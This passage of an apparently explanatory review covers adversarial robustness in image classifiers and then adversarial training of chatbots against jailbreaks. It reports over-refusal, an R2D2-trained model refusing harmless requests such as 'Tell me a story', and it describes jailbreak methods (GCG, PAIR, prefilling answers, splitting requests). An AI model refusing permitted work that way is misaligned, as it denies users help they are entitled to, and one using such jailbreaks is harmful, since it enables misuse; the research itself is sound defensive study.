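The study was small, and the labellers knew what the team was investigating. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so one aimed at human vision might find more changes that fool people. Even so, a leaderboard score of 100% at 8/255 would require a network to give answers that people consider wrong, and the realistic target is somewhere above 90%. But people could still recognise 1,902 of the 2,629 images that fooled the network, or 72%, so most of its failures were real mistakes.

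Bartoldson and colleagues suggested removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction favours the network, because they checked only the images it had got wrong. An attack might also be able to change the content of some images it got right while staying within the budget, as happened with the MNIST digits, and the network would then be wrong to keep its answer. The set of invalid images also depends on which network the attack targets, so each new network would need its own human check.

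### Do real attackers make small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Most papers on defences presented robustness to small changes as a matter of security, and Gilmer's group asked which attackers would be limited to small changes. The group included Goodfellow, whose own work had done much to establish the small-change setting. They sorted attackers by what each must preserve.

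| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Change a given input so that nobody can tell | No convincing example found |
| Change a given input but keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Produce any input that doesn't look suspicious | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Produce any input that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
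| Produce anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The pirate streaming the boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the result. A spammer starts from scratch, so there is no original image to stay close to. In many cases an attacker would benefit from a less noticeable change, for instance by staying undetected longer, but could still succeed with an obvious one.

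The usual example in the literature was a street sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing signs. They doubted that anyone would want a sign classifier that resisted tiny changes but did worse on ordinary signs.

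They also argued that if attackers did have to hide their changes, norms would be a poor way to describe the limit. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is almost invisible but counts as a large change in every norm. Raising the budget enough to allow such shifts would also allow changes that anyone can see.

Mądry and colleagues opened their 2017 paper by citing self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection as reasons to care about security. Gilmer and colleagues examined all three and found that none fitted the rule that attackers can make only small changes. A malware author can rewrite or encrypt a program freely as long as it still runs, and someone trying to get past a face scanner and a guard would do better with a good mask than with a subtle pattern. Gilmer and colleagues did not object to studying small changes for other purposes, such as improving how well networks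 generalise, so their critique does not apply to Mądry's later case for robust training as a way to get better models.

### The case for small budgets

The best argument for norm-bounded tests is that they make robustness claims exact enough to check. A norm sets the limit with one number, whereas a person has to judge every attacked image if the limit is that "the content stays the same". The MNIST study above needed several people per image and covered only a few hundred images.

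The record supports this argument. Gilmer and colleagues were uneasy that later work had shown 18 defences to be less robust than their developers reported. But attackers could refute the developers' claims only because those claims named a budget and a dataset. The same precision lets us say that PGD training held up at 8/255.

Mądry and Kolter argue that robustness to small changes is necessary. Their argument is sound for attackers who upload files, because anyone who can make large changes can also make small ones. It is weaker for attacks on physical objects, where distance, lighting and the camera blur any change that depends on exact pixel values. It fails once the perturbation budget is large enough to alter what the picture shows, as the standard budget is for some MNIST digits.

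Neither argument shows which real system such robustness would protect, and on that point the critics had the better case. The 2017 paper offered its L∞ guarantee as a stepping stone to broader resistance. A score at 8/255 can't show whether the guarantee leads there, because the test includes only the kind of perturbation the network trained on.

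## Does the protection extend to kinds of attack not used in training?

Mądry and colleagues described their 2017 networks as "robust to a wide range of adversarial attacks". The attacks varied in method, but nearly all of them changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST or 8/255 on CIFAR-10. An unforeseen attack may exceed that limit by changing a few pixels a lot, rotating the picture, covering part of it with a patch or filling it with fog.

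Judging how far L∞ training protects against such an attack requires comparing the L∞-trained network with an undefended network and with one trained on the new attack itself. The protection has not transferred if the L∞-trained network does no better than the undefended one, and has transferred fully if it matches the one trained on the attack.

### How far the norms overlap

A network that resists every L∞ change of size 8/255 automatically resists every L2 or L1 change of that size, because a change with an L2 or L1 length of 8/255 can't move any single value by more than 8/255. But the usual L2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, about 16 times larger.

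An attacker can spread that 0.5 evenly over all 3,072 values, which changes each by about 2/255, well inside the L∞ limit. Concentrating it on one pixel instead changes the red, green and blue values by 74/255 each, nine times the limit. An L1 budget of 12 allows either changing every value by 1/255 or turning four black pixels white. L∞ training covers the spread-out changes, so how well the protection transfers depends on how much more damage the concentrated ones can do.

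### The MNIST network under other norms

Four months after the MIT paper, *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017) tested the MIT group's defended MNIST network with an elastic-net attack, which penalises the L1 and L2 size of a change and so tends to alter few pixels by a lot. Sharma and Chen ran the attack on three undefended networks and showed the resulting images to the defended one. On 1,000 test digits, a mild setting fooled it 39.9% of the time with an average L1 change of 19, as much as turning 19 of the 784 pixels from black to white. A stronger setting fooled it 94.5% of the time with an L1 change of 34. PGD with an enlarged L∞ budget needed an L1 change of 271 to succeed almost every time.

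The successful elastic-net images broke the rules of the MIT challenge, since their largest pixel change averaged between 0.8 and 1.0, so they don't contradict the group's L∞ claim. Sharma and Chen objected to the rule itself, calling it an "unrealistic constraint on the attacker". Raising the L∞ limit didn't solve the problem either, because PGD training at 0.4 produced a network that classified only 11.35% of the digits correctly, with or without an attack.

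Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, concluded that the MIT network had overfitted to the L∞ norm and remained highly vulnerable to L2 and L0 changes. They instead trained a separate generative model for each digit. One version kept 80% accuracy under L2 changes and 78% when the attacker could change 12 pixels, but only 8% under L∞ changes of 0.3. Another version, which first turned every pixel black or white, kept 77% under L∞ changes but only 39% under L2. So this defence, though quite different from adversarial training, was also strong in one norm and weak in another.

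Tramèr and Boneh (2019) report the most complete measurements in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They trained networks with the MIT group's MNIST architecture, each on one kind of change to the images, and tested each network on 1,000 digits with both gradient-based and gradient-free attacks.

| Trained on | L∞ 0.3, all attacks | L1 10, gradient attack | L1 10, all attacks | L2 2, PGD | L2 2, all attacks |
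|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.0% | 13.0% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 8.5% |
| L∞ | 91.1% | 66.9% | 12.1% | 78.1% | 11.3% |
| L1 | 0.0% | 78.6% | 78.5% | 53.0% | 50.6% |
| L2 | 0.4% | 70.4% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% |

The L∞-trained network appears robust in every norm under gradient-based attacks, but under gradient-free attacks it does no better than an undefended network against L1 changes and hardly better against L2 changes. Protection transfers much better between L1 and L2, but training in neither norm helps against L∞ changes.

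Tramèr and Boneh traced the masked gradients to the thresholding filters that the MIT group had found in 2017. One such filter outputs 0.6 × (x − 0.3) when a pixel's value x is above 0.3, and zero otherwise. Most MNIST pixels are black, with x = 0. An L∞ attacker can't raise them past 0.3, so the filter stays off and the rest of the network has a smooth loss that PGD can follow. An L1 or L2 attacker can turn some black pixels fully white, which switches the filter on with an output of 0.42. But at x = 0 the slope is zero, so the gradient is almost no help in choosing which of the hundreds of black pixels to change. An attack that tries changes and checks the network's output still finds the right ones.

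Tramèr and Boneh still thought it "somewhat unfair" to call this overfitting, because the network did exactly what it was trained to do. But their finding qualifies the earlier record of PGD training by showing that strong multi-step attacks during training don't always prevent gradient masking. When they trained a network on L∞, L1 and L2 changes together, it learned the same filters and masked its gradients in L1 and L2.

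### Rotations, shifts and patches

Some changes, such as small rotations and shifts, barely alter what a picture shows but are large in every norm. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) studied them in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Mądry was part of the group, so the MIT researchers were looking beyond norms within months of their first paper. They searched for attacks by following the gradient, testing a grid of settings, and picking the worst of several random ones. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), accuracy fell by 34% to 90% depending on the network and dataset, even though training had included randomly transformed images.

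Grid search doesn't need a gradient, so it is especially hard to defeat by masking gradients. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction has only 49 whole-pixel settings, and an attacker can try them all with a range of rotations.

L∞ training hardly protects against rotations and shifts. In Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 test, with shifts of up to three pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees, an undefended network kept 5.9% accuracy and one trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 kept about 9%. A network trained on rotations and shifts kept about 83%, but it had no robustness to L∞ changes. On MNIST, the L∞-trained network kept 0.2%. Tramèr and Boneh also noted that L∞ training had sometimes made networks more vulnerable to rotations.

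Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019), studied attacks that someone could carry out on real objects, such as stickers on a stop sign or patterned glasses worn to fool a face-recognition system. These attacks can change a small area of the image by any amount, whereas L∞ training prepares a network for small changes across the whole image. PGD training gave very limited protection against them. Training on images with a small, adversarially coloured rectangle pasted in worked much better, so the min-max method still helped when the threat model matched the attack. Kang, Sun and colleagues, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), pointed out that this test covered only attacks that block part of the image, on narrow datasets.

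### Why one kind of robustness can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that conflicts like these can be unavoidable. They used the artificial problem that Tsipras and colleagues had built to study lost accuracy, in which an L∞ attacker can reverse the 10,000 weak features but not the one strong feature. They added an L1 attacker with a budget of 2, who can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but can barely affect the weak ones, because their sum averages 300 and the attack can move it by only 2.

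A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attacker but fails completely against the L1 attacker. One that averages the weak features has the reverse problem.

No classifier can do better on average against the two attacks than one that always gives the same answer. The L∞ attacker can take inputs from class +1 and reverse their weak features, and the L1 attacker can take inputs from class −1 and flip their strong feature. Both produce the same distribution of inputs, in which the strong feature usually indicates +1 and the weak features indicate −1, so a classifier can't distinguish the two attacks. If it answers +1 on 70% of these inputs, it is right on 70% of the first attacker's and 30% of the second's. The same holds with the classes swapped, so its accuracies against the two attacks always add up to 100%.

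They proved a similar result for rotations and shifts. If the strong feature sits at one place in a grid, a small shift can hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can resist such shifts by ignoring every position the strong feature might move to, but that leaves only the weak features, which an L∞ attacker controls.

The proof requires perturbation budgets large enough to reverse each kind of feature completely. Tramèr and Boneh warned that the distributions it uses are much simpler than real data, so results about them don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. Their experiments confirm that photographs are a less extreme case.

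### Training on several kinds of attack at once

If protection doesn't extend to other attacks by itself, a developer can add those attacks to the training. Tramèr and Boneh ran every attack on each image, then trained either on the result with the highest loss or on all the results. Training on the highest-loss result gave these accuracies on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of 7.84.

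| Trained on | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Attacker picks the worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

A single network that matched both specialists would score at most 66.2% in the last column, so combining the two lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Combining L∞ changes with rotations and shifts also lowered it by about 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on MNIST. The combination that failed was all three norms on MNIST, where the best network kept 52.4% accuracy although the weakest specialist had 71.8% in its own norm.

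An attacker can also mix attacks, for example by rotating the image half as far and then using half the L∞ budget. This lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network trained on both attacks from 65.7% to 56.0%, and that of the MNIST network from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ with L1 lowered accuracy much less, from 61.1% to 58.0%. In a linear model, such a mix is no stronger than the better of the two attacks, because if the full L∞ attack lowers the score by 4 and the full L1 attack by 2, half of each lowers it by only 3. Rotations don't combine with L∞ attacks in this way, so a network that resists each attack separately may still fail against a mix.

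Maini, Wong and Kolter, in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, found a better way to train against several norms. Separate attacks each explore only their own region. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds one perturbation that can switch between norms:

1. Start from the unaltered image.
2. From the current perturbation, take one L∞ step, one L2 step and one L1 step, as three alternatives.
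3. Pull each alternative back inside the budget for its own norm.
4. Keep the one with the highest loss and discard the other two.
5. Repeat, then train on the final perturbation.

They tested each network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a range of attacks, limiting perturbations to 0.03 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1.

| Trained on | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Attacker picks the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
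| L∞ | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| L1 | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| All three, multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the extra coverage reduced L∞ robustness by only 2.7 points and clean accuracy by only 2.2 points compared with L∞ training alone, and it tripled accuracy against an attacker free to choose the norm. Accuracy under L2 attacks was even higher than that of the model trained only on L2 attacks. The two simpler strategies reached 34.9% and 40.6% in the last column.

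The L1 row differs sharply from the previous table, where L1 training gave good protection in both norms. Maini and colleagues found that their L1-trained network resisted an L1 version of PGD reasonably well but not attacks that ignore gradients. Tramèr and Boneh had earlier run into a related problem, in which the network overfitted to their L1 attack when it changed the same share of pixels at every step, and they had to vary the share at random. L1 training evidently depends on details that don't matter for L∞ training.

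On MNIST, multi steepest descent reached 58.4% accuracy against the worst of the three norms, compared with 3.7% for L∞ training, but accuracy under L∞ changes alone fell from 90.3% to 62.7%. The method was easier to tune than the alternatives. About 40% of its training runs passed 50% robust accuracy, while training on the strongest separate attack passed 40% robust accuracy in only a tenth of the settings tried. The method still requires a list of attacks in advance, and running several attacks on every image multiplies the computation needed for training.

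### Attacks that no network had trained on

Kang and colleagues wanted to measure protection against attacks that a defender had not listed. They wrote four new ones and added two existing ones:

- JPEG changes the numbers that describe an image in its compressed form, so the distortion looks like bad compression.
- Fog and Snow draw artificial weather and adjust it to cause errors.
- Gabor covers the image with a striped kind of noise.
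- Elastic warps the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber.
- L1 makes concentrated changes of the kind described above.

Random fog or snow of the same kind hardly affected the networks, but adversarial snow could cause confident errors even when its flakes were fainter than those in the random snow.

Raw accuracies under such different attacks aren't comparable, so Kang and colleagues scaled them. For each attack they chose six strengths. At each strength they recorded the best accuracy that any network achieved after adversarial training on that attack. The score is

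score = 100 × (sum of the tested network's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies)

If the specialists average 60% across the six strengths and the tested network averages 30%, its score is 50. Testing at only one strength can be misleading. One L2-trained network seemed to resist Elastic at low strengths but lost that protection at high ones. The final figure, mUAR, is the average of the scores for the six unforeseen attacks.

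They trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, each with one attack type at one strength. The test attacks ran for 200 steps and targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score under L∞ | Score under L2 | mUAR, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
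| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |

L∞ training at 4/255 tripled the score against attacks not used in training, while lowering clean accuracy by less than 3 points. L2 training raised the score further but lowered clean accuracy by 10 points. It substantially improved scores against every attack except Fog, even Elastic, Gabor and Snow, which look nothing like small pixel changes.

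The abstract's claim that existing defences "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks" is harsher than these numbers warrant, but it is fair by comparison with specialists, which score above 80 and often above 90 on their own attacks. Half the possible robustness is poor for a security measure, though it is still some protection.

As the L∞ training budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the L∞ score kept improving while the scores for L2 and the unforeseen attacks fell. A developer who checked only the L∞ score would have judged the 16/255 network the better one. Training on L∞ and L2 together took twice the computation of L2 training and raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9.

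In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin and colleagues found a related pattern with ordinary image corruptions. Adversarial training made networks better at handling random noise and some kinds of blur but worse at handling fog and low contrast. Noise changes neighbouring pixels independently, much as a small adversarial perturbation does, while fog changes large areas smoothly. Adversarial training discourages a network from using fine detail, so the network relies more on the broad patterns of light and dark that fog disturbs. That would fit the exception Kang and colleagues found, although their fog was adversarial.

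They also tested defences that use no adversarial examples. AugMix, which blends several random alterations of each training image, raised a standard network's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. Training on about a billion images raised another network's mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. Both gains are smaller than those from adversarial training, but neither came with its usual loss of accuracy on clean images.

### Looking for a broader threat model

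Another approach is to replace the pixel norm with a measure closer to human vision. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi used LPIPS, a distance that compares the internal signals two images produce in a neural network. Images that look alike tend to produce similar signals, even when one has been slightly shifted or recoloured in a way that would be large in a pixel norm. They trained a network against the worst image within a fixed LPIPS distance of each training image, then tested it against L∞, L2, spatial, recolouring and JPEG attacks, none of them used in training. Its accuracy against the worst of the five was more than double that of the next best network.

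This approach uses a neural network to measure distance, so that network's mistakes carry over into the threat model. Still, this is the clearest evidence that the choice of threat model limits the spread of protection more than the min-max method does.

Other researchers have added a training penalty that limits how strongly a network reacts to perturbations. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, reports that combining such a penalty with LPIPS training gave the best results at the time against unforeseen attacks. A stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy. *Position* also notes that most of this research covers changes too small to notice, and that nobody can predict well which other attacks a given defence will resist.

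### Tests on recent networks

Most of the networks above are small or date from 2019, but two later studies suggest that the same weakness persisted as L∞ robustness improved.

Dai and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, in a benchmark called MultiRobustBench. According to Talluri's summary in *AUTO-ART* (2026), average robustness across the attacks had improved, but under the worst attack the networks did worse than random guessing. That worst case comes from 180 combinations of type and strength, some of them severe, so the test is harsher than the usual one. In 2025, Dai and colleagues presented a method that retrains a network as new attacks appear, since developers can't foresee them all.

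Talluri tested ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with published L∞ accuracies from 43% to 71%, against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. Average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points lower than the L∞ figure, and accuracy in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. The networks were least accurate against L1 attacks, as the CIFAR-10 networks of 2019 had been.

This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and some of its numbers conflict. The abstract gives the gap between average and worst-case robustness as 23.5 points, but the body gives it as 11.2. Talluri also claims that a network with 70.69% L∞ accuracy falls below a 40% threshold on the L1 test, although a drop of 23.5 points would leave it at 47%. The L1 test used a single attack, at budgets from 1 to 10, so the drop isn't comparable with the 35 points that Maini and colleagues measured at a budget of 12. The ordering of the norms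 is easier to trust than the size of the gaps, because the earlier studies found the same ordering.

### Does "no transfer" overstate the case?

The results are easier to compare if we divide the L∞-trained network's gain over an undefended network by the specialist's gain. If an undefended network keeps 10% accuracy, a specialist 70% and the L∞-trained network 25%, the gains are 15 and 60 points, so the transfer is a quarter. The table applies this calculation to the measurements above.

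| Trained on | Tested on | Share of the specialist's gain |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | L1 10 | none |
| MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | L2 2 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | rotations and shifts | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 4/255 | L1 7.84 | 25% |
| ImageNet subset, L∞ 4/255 | six unforeseen attacks | 33% |
| ImageNet subset, L2 9.4 | six unforeseen attacks | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, L1 7.84 | L∞ 4/255 | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 0.03 | L2 0.5 | 93% |

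The last figure assumes that an undefended network would keep no accuracy under attack, since Maini and colleagues didn't report a result for one. In the ImageNet rows, a score of 100 stands for a specialist's result. All the shares depend on the attack budgets. A larger L2 budget on CIFAR-10, for example, would allow more concentrated changes and probably lower the 93%.

On photographs, L∞ training gives strong protection against small L2 changes and some protection against L1 changes, warping and artificial snow. The claim that protection does not transfer to other attacks is therefore wrong in general, though it holds for rotations and for the MNIST network. The MNIST result became the best-known example partly because it came first, but it is unusual because it results from the network's thresholding filters.

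For security, however, a network's weakest point matters more than its average robustness, because an attacker can choose the attack. Maini and colleagues' L∞-trained network kept 50.7% accuracy against L∞ attacks and 57.3% against L2 attacks, but only 15.6% against an attacker who could pick the norm for each image. A developer who knows the likely attacks can close much of that gap by training on all of them, at least on CIFAR-10. Against a new kind of attack, the developer would have to rely on partial protection whose size nobody can yet predict.

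## Did the method carry over to language models?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, called jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. A jailbreak is the text counterpart of an adversarial example, and since 2024 several groups have trained language models against jailbreaks with a version of the min-max loop. This training made the models much harder to misuse with the attacks it covered. But the groups had no budget for text that defines what a defence should withstand, as 8/255 does for images.

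### What changes when the input is text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. PGD can raise a pixel value from 128 to 130, but it can't make a similarly small change to a token. An attacker has to swap whole tokens, and with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens.

The perturbation budget is also hard to apply to text. A small L∞ change usually leaves a photograph's content alone, so the right label stays the same. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one token and reverses the meaning, while translating the sentence changes every token and keeps the meaning. For jailbreaks, the meaning of the prompt hardly matters, since the model should withhold the harmful answer whatever the user types. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) therefore treated jailbreaks as a separate problem in *HarmBench*,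 a test suite of 510 harmful requests. Image attacks make bounded changes that preserve meaning, whereas their attackers could use any input. Adversarial training for images smooths a network's behaviour around each input, while for chatbots it restricts what the model may write.

Counting errors is harder too. A classifier's answer can be checked against a label, but a harmful answer can take many forms. Mazeika and colleagues trained another language model to judge the answers. It agreed with human labels 93% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4 and 70% for an earlier test that mostly checked for refusals. A 7% error rate in the judge makes it hard to compare defences whose failure rates are in single figures.

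The training loss has to change as well. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, built it from three parts:

loss = log p(harmful answer | x′) − log p(refusal | x′) − log p(good answer | harmless request)

Here p is the probability the model gives to an answer, and x′ is a harmful request after the attacker has modified it. The first part makes the harmful answer less likely, the second makes a refusal more likely, and the third stops the model from refusing everything. Because the attacker only tries to raise the probability of the harmful answer, the first part is a min-max problem in the 2017 sense, but the second isn't, so Danskin's theorem doesn't cover the second part.

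Three methods use losses of this kind and differ mainly in the attacker.

| Method | What replaces the inner maximisation | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | an automated search for token strings | the length of the string, with any tokens allowed |
| Embedding-space training | ten gradient steps on the vectors that represent the tokens | an L2 change of 5% to 10% of the average vector's size, for each token |
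| Latent adversarial training | PGD on the model's internal signals at four layers | a separate L2 limit at each layer, which the developers tune by trial |

### Training on prompts found by search

R2D2, the method in *HarmBench*, uses an automated attack called GCG. GCG took about 20 minutes to find one prompt against a model with 7 billion weights, so attacking every example from scratch, as PGD training does, was impractical. Mazeika and colleagues instead reused their attacks, an idea from "free" adversarial training. They kept a pool of 180 adversarial prompts, and before each weight update they drew eight and improved them for five search steps. Every 50 updates they replaced a fifth of the pool. Training ran for 500 updates and took 16 hours on eight GPUs.

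After R2D2 training, GCG succeeded against the model 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Those are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of training. *MixAT* (2025), which proposes a rival method, makes a closer comparison. On 40 requests, GCG succeeded 85% of the time against Zephyr, a closely related model without R2D2, and never against the R2D2 version. Mazeika and colleagues reported smaller gains against attacks unlike GCG, and suggested that training might need to include several kinds of attack.

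They measured the loss in helpfulness as half a point on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation (6.0, against 6.5 for a comparable model), but this understated it. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the model refused "Tell me a story" because it was phrased as a command, like the harmful requests in its training set. When they phrased requests politely, the model answered this one, but it also answered harmful ones. In *MixAT*'s test of 40 harmless commands, it answered only 30%. The problem had not shown up on benchmarks such as MMLU because researchers usually run them without chat formatting, and the model refused mostly in chats.

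### Perturbing the embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a vector, its embedding, which can be changed by a small amount. Xhonneux and colleagues used this to bring back gradient steps much like those of PGD. The perturbed vectors generally match no real token, so users can't produce them by typing. The researchers set out to test whether learning to resist these perturbations also helps against real prompts.

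They applied the method to several models with 2 to 7 billion weights and attacked them with GCG and two methods that write more natural jailbreaks. Every model became more robust on average, and one version of Phi-3-mini resisted all the attacks on 40 requests. When they repeated the fine-tuning on another model without the attack, robustness didn't improve, which is good evidence that the inner maximisation caused the gains. They also reported a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, but this is weaker support than it sounds because their p-value (0.0075) fits a sample of only four models.

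PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts to jailbreak another, still often succeeded against two of the models. Scores on standard benchmarks fell slightly. A larger perturbation budget made the models more robust but reduced their abilities further, much as on CIFAR-10.

Xhonneux and colleagues counted at least 299 times fewer passes through the network with their method than with R2D2. The saving in money is smaller, as *MixAT* estimates that training Zephyr costs about $20 with this method and $192 with R2D2.

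The budget plays a different role for language models than for images. Nobody would call a chatbot safe against changes of up to 7.5% of an embedding's size, because users aren't limited to such changes. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch et al., 2026) sets the budget to infinity and limits the attack only by its number of steps, so that there is one less setting to tune.

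### Perturbing internal activations

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, moved the attack deeper into the network. They suspected that ordinary fine-tuning hides harmful abilities without removing them, and that a model represents ideas more abstractly in its middle layers than in its input. Their attack makes a particular harmful answer more likely by changing the signals between layers, at four evenly spaced depths and only at the prompt's tokens.

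They reported these success rates for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Most of the drop in GCG's success rate came from plain refusal training, without an attacker. The adversarial part made the bigger difference against PAIR, which seems to have succeeded more often after refusal training alone. The last column combines embedding and latent attacks, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the latent ones. MMLU accuracy fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On an earlier Llama model, the training took about 1/36 as many GPU-hours as R2D2. Sheshadri and colleagues also attacked the Llama-3 model by hand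 and found it relatively hard, but not impossible, to jailbreak.

### What later tests found

*MixAT* compared the three methods on the same 40 requests, trying each request directly and with six kinds of attack. It counted a method as failing on a request if any of the seven attempts worked, the same rule as in AutoAttack. The last column gives the share of questions each model answered from a set of 250 harmless ones written to catch models that refuse too much.

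| Model and training | GCG | Persuasive rewording | At least one attack | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, no defence | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Zephyr, R2D2 | 0.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Zephyr, embedding (released model) | 5.0% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Zephyr, latent (retrained, version 1) | 45.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Zephyr, latent (retrained, version 2) | 20.0% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
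| Llama-3-8B, no defence | 47.5% | 45.0% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, embedding (retrained) | 7.5% | 30.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent (released model) | 0.0% | 22.5% | 40.0% | 63.6% |

R2D2 stopped the attack it was trained against but let through two-thirds of the persuasive rewordings. Image models show a similar gap when they are trained against one norm and tested on another. The released model from latent adversarial training did best, but the testers couldn't match it with the public code. The second version of Zephyr they trained this way scored 22.9% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. The testers were promoting a competing method and may have tuned the others less carefully.

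The studies also contradict each other. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against embedding training on Zephyr. *MixAT* found the reverse, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the released embedding model. For the original Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues measured 8.9% under PAIR and *MixAT* measured 67.5%. The requests, the judge and the attack's settings probably account for much of this. Still, the choice of test changed the measured success rate by more than most of the defences did. On the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network, by comparison, the strongest attacks give results within a fraction of a percentage point of each other.

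### The argument that the field is going backwards

Rando, Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr give the pessimistic view in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026). Carlini and Tramèr had broken many of the image defences described earlier. Rando and colleagues note that robustness to 8/255 is a toy problem that remains unsolved after a decade, and argue that the language-model version is worse in three ways.

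Adversarial robustness is less clearly defined for language models than for image classifiers. "Harmful" has no formal meaning, and there is no sensible limit to place on the attacker when any prompt might work. Attackers with a model's weights may even fine-tune it, which would be pointless against an image classifier because they could train it to be inaccurate.

Worst-case attacks are harder to find for language models than for image models. On images, PGD uses gradients to find attacks close to the worst case, and automated attacks outperform people. On text, people still find better attacks than algorithms do, and no one knows how far the attacks used in training fall short of the worst case.

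Robustness is harder to evaluate in language models. The judges that score their answers are also language models, which make mistakes and can be attacked. A defence that filters answers much as the judge does can score almost perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses. Companies change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat a test exactly. A model that refuses everything is perfectly safe, so each test also has to measure usefulness, which depends on who is asking for what.

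Rando and colleagues consider the objection that jailbreaks might be the easier problem, because a classifier must label every image correctly while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs. They answer that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are measurably harder to attack than older ones. They concede that this may be true on average but say that the worst case has "barely improved". The developers' reports behind this second objection can't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because a new model also differs from its predecessor in many other ways.

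### Evidence of progress

The best counter-evidence comes from *MixAT*'s own method, which applies the embedding attack during training to persuasive rewordings of each request as well as to the original. After this training, at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests for Zephyr, 25% for Llama-3-8B, 15% for a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and 7.5% for one with 32 billion. Without a defence, the figures were 90% to 100%. Several of the test attacks weren't used in training, so some of the protection carried over. Generating the training attacks in advance on the original model, instead of against the current weights, at least doubled the attack success rate for both Zephyr and Llama-3-8B. This supports the central idea of 2017, that the attacker should keep adapting to the model during training.

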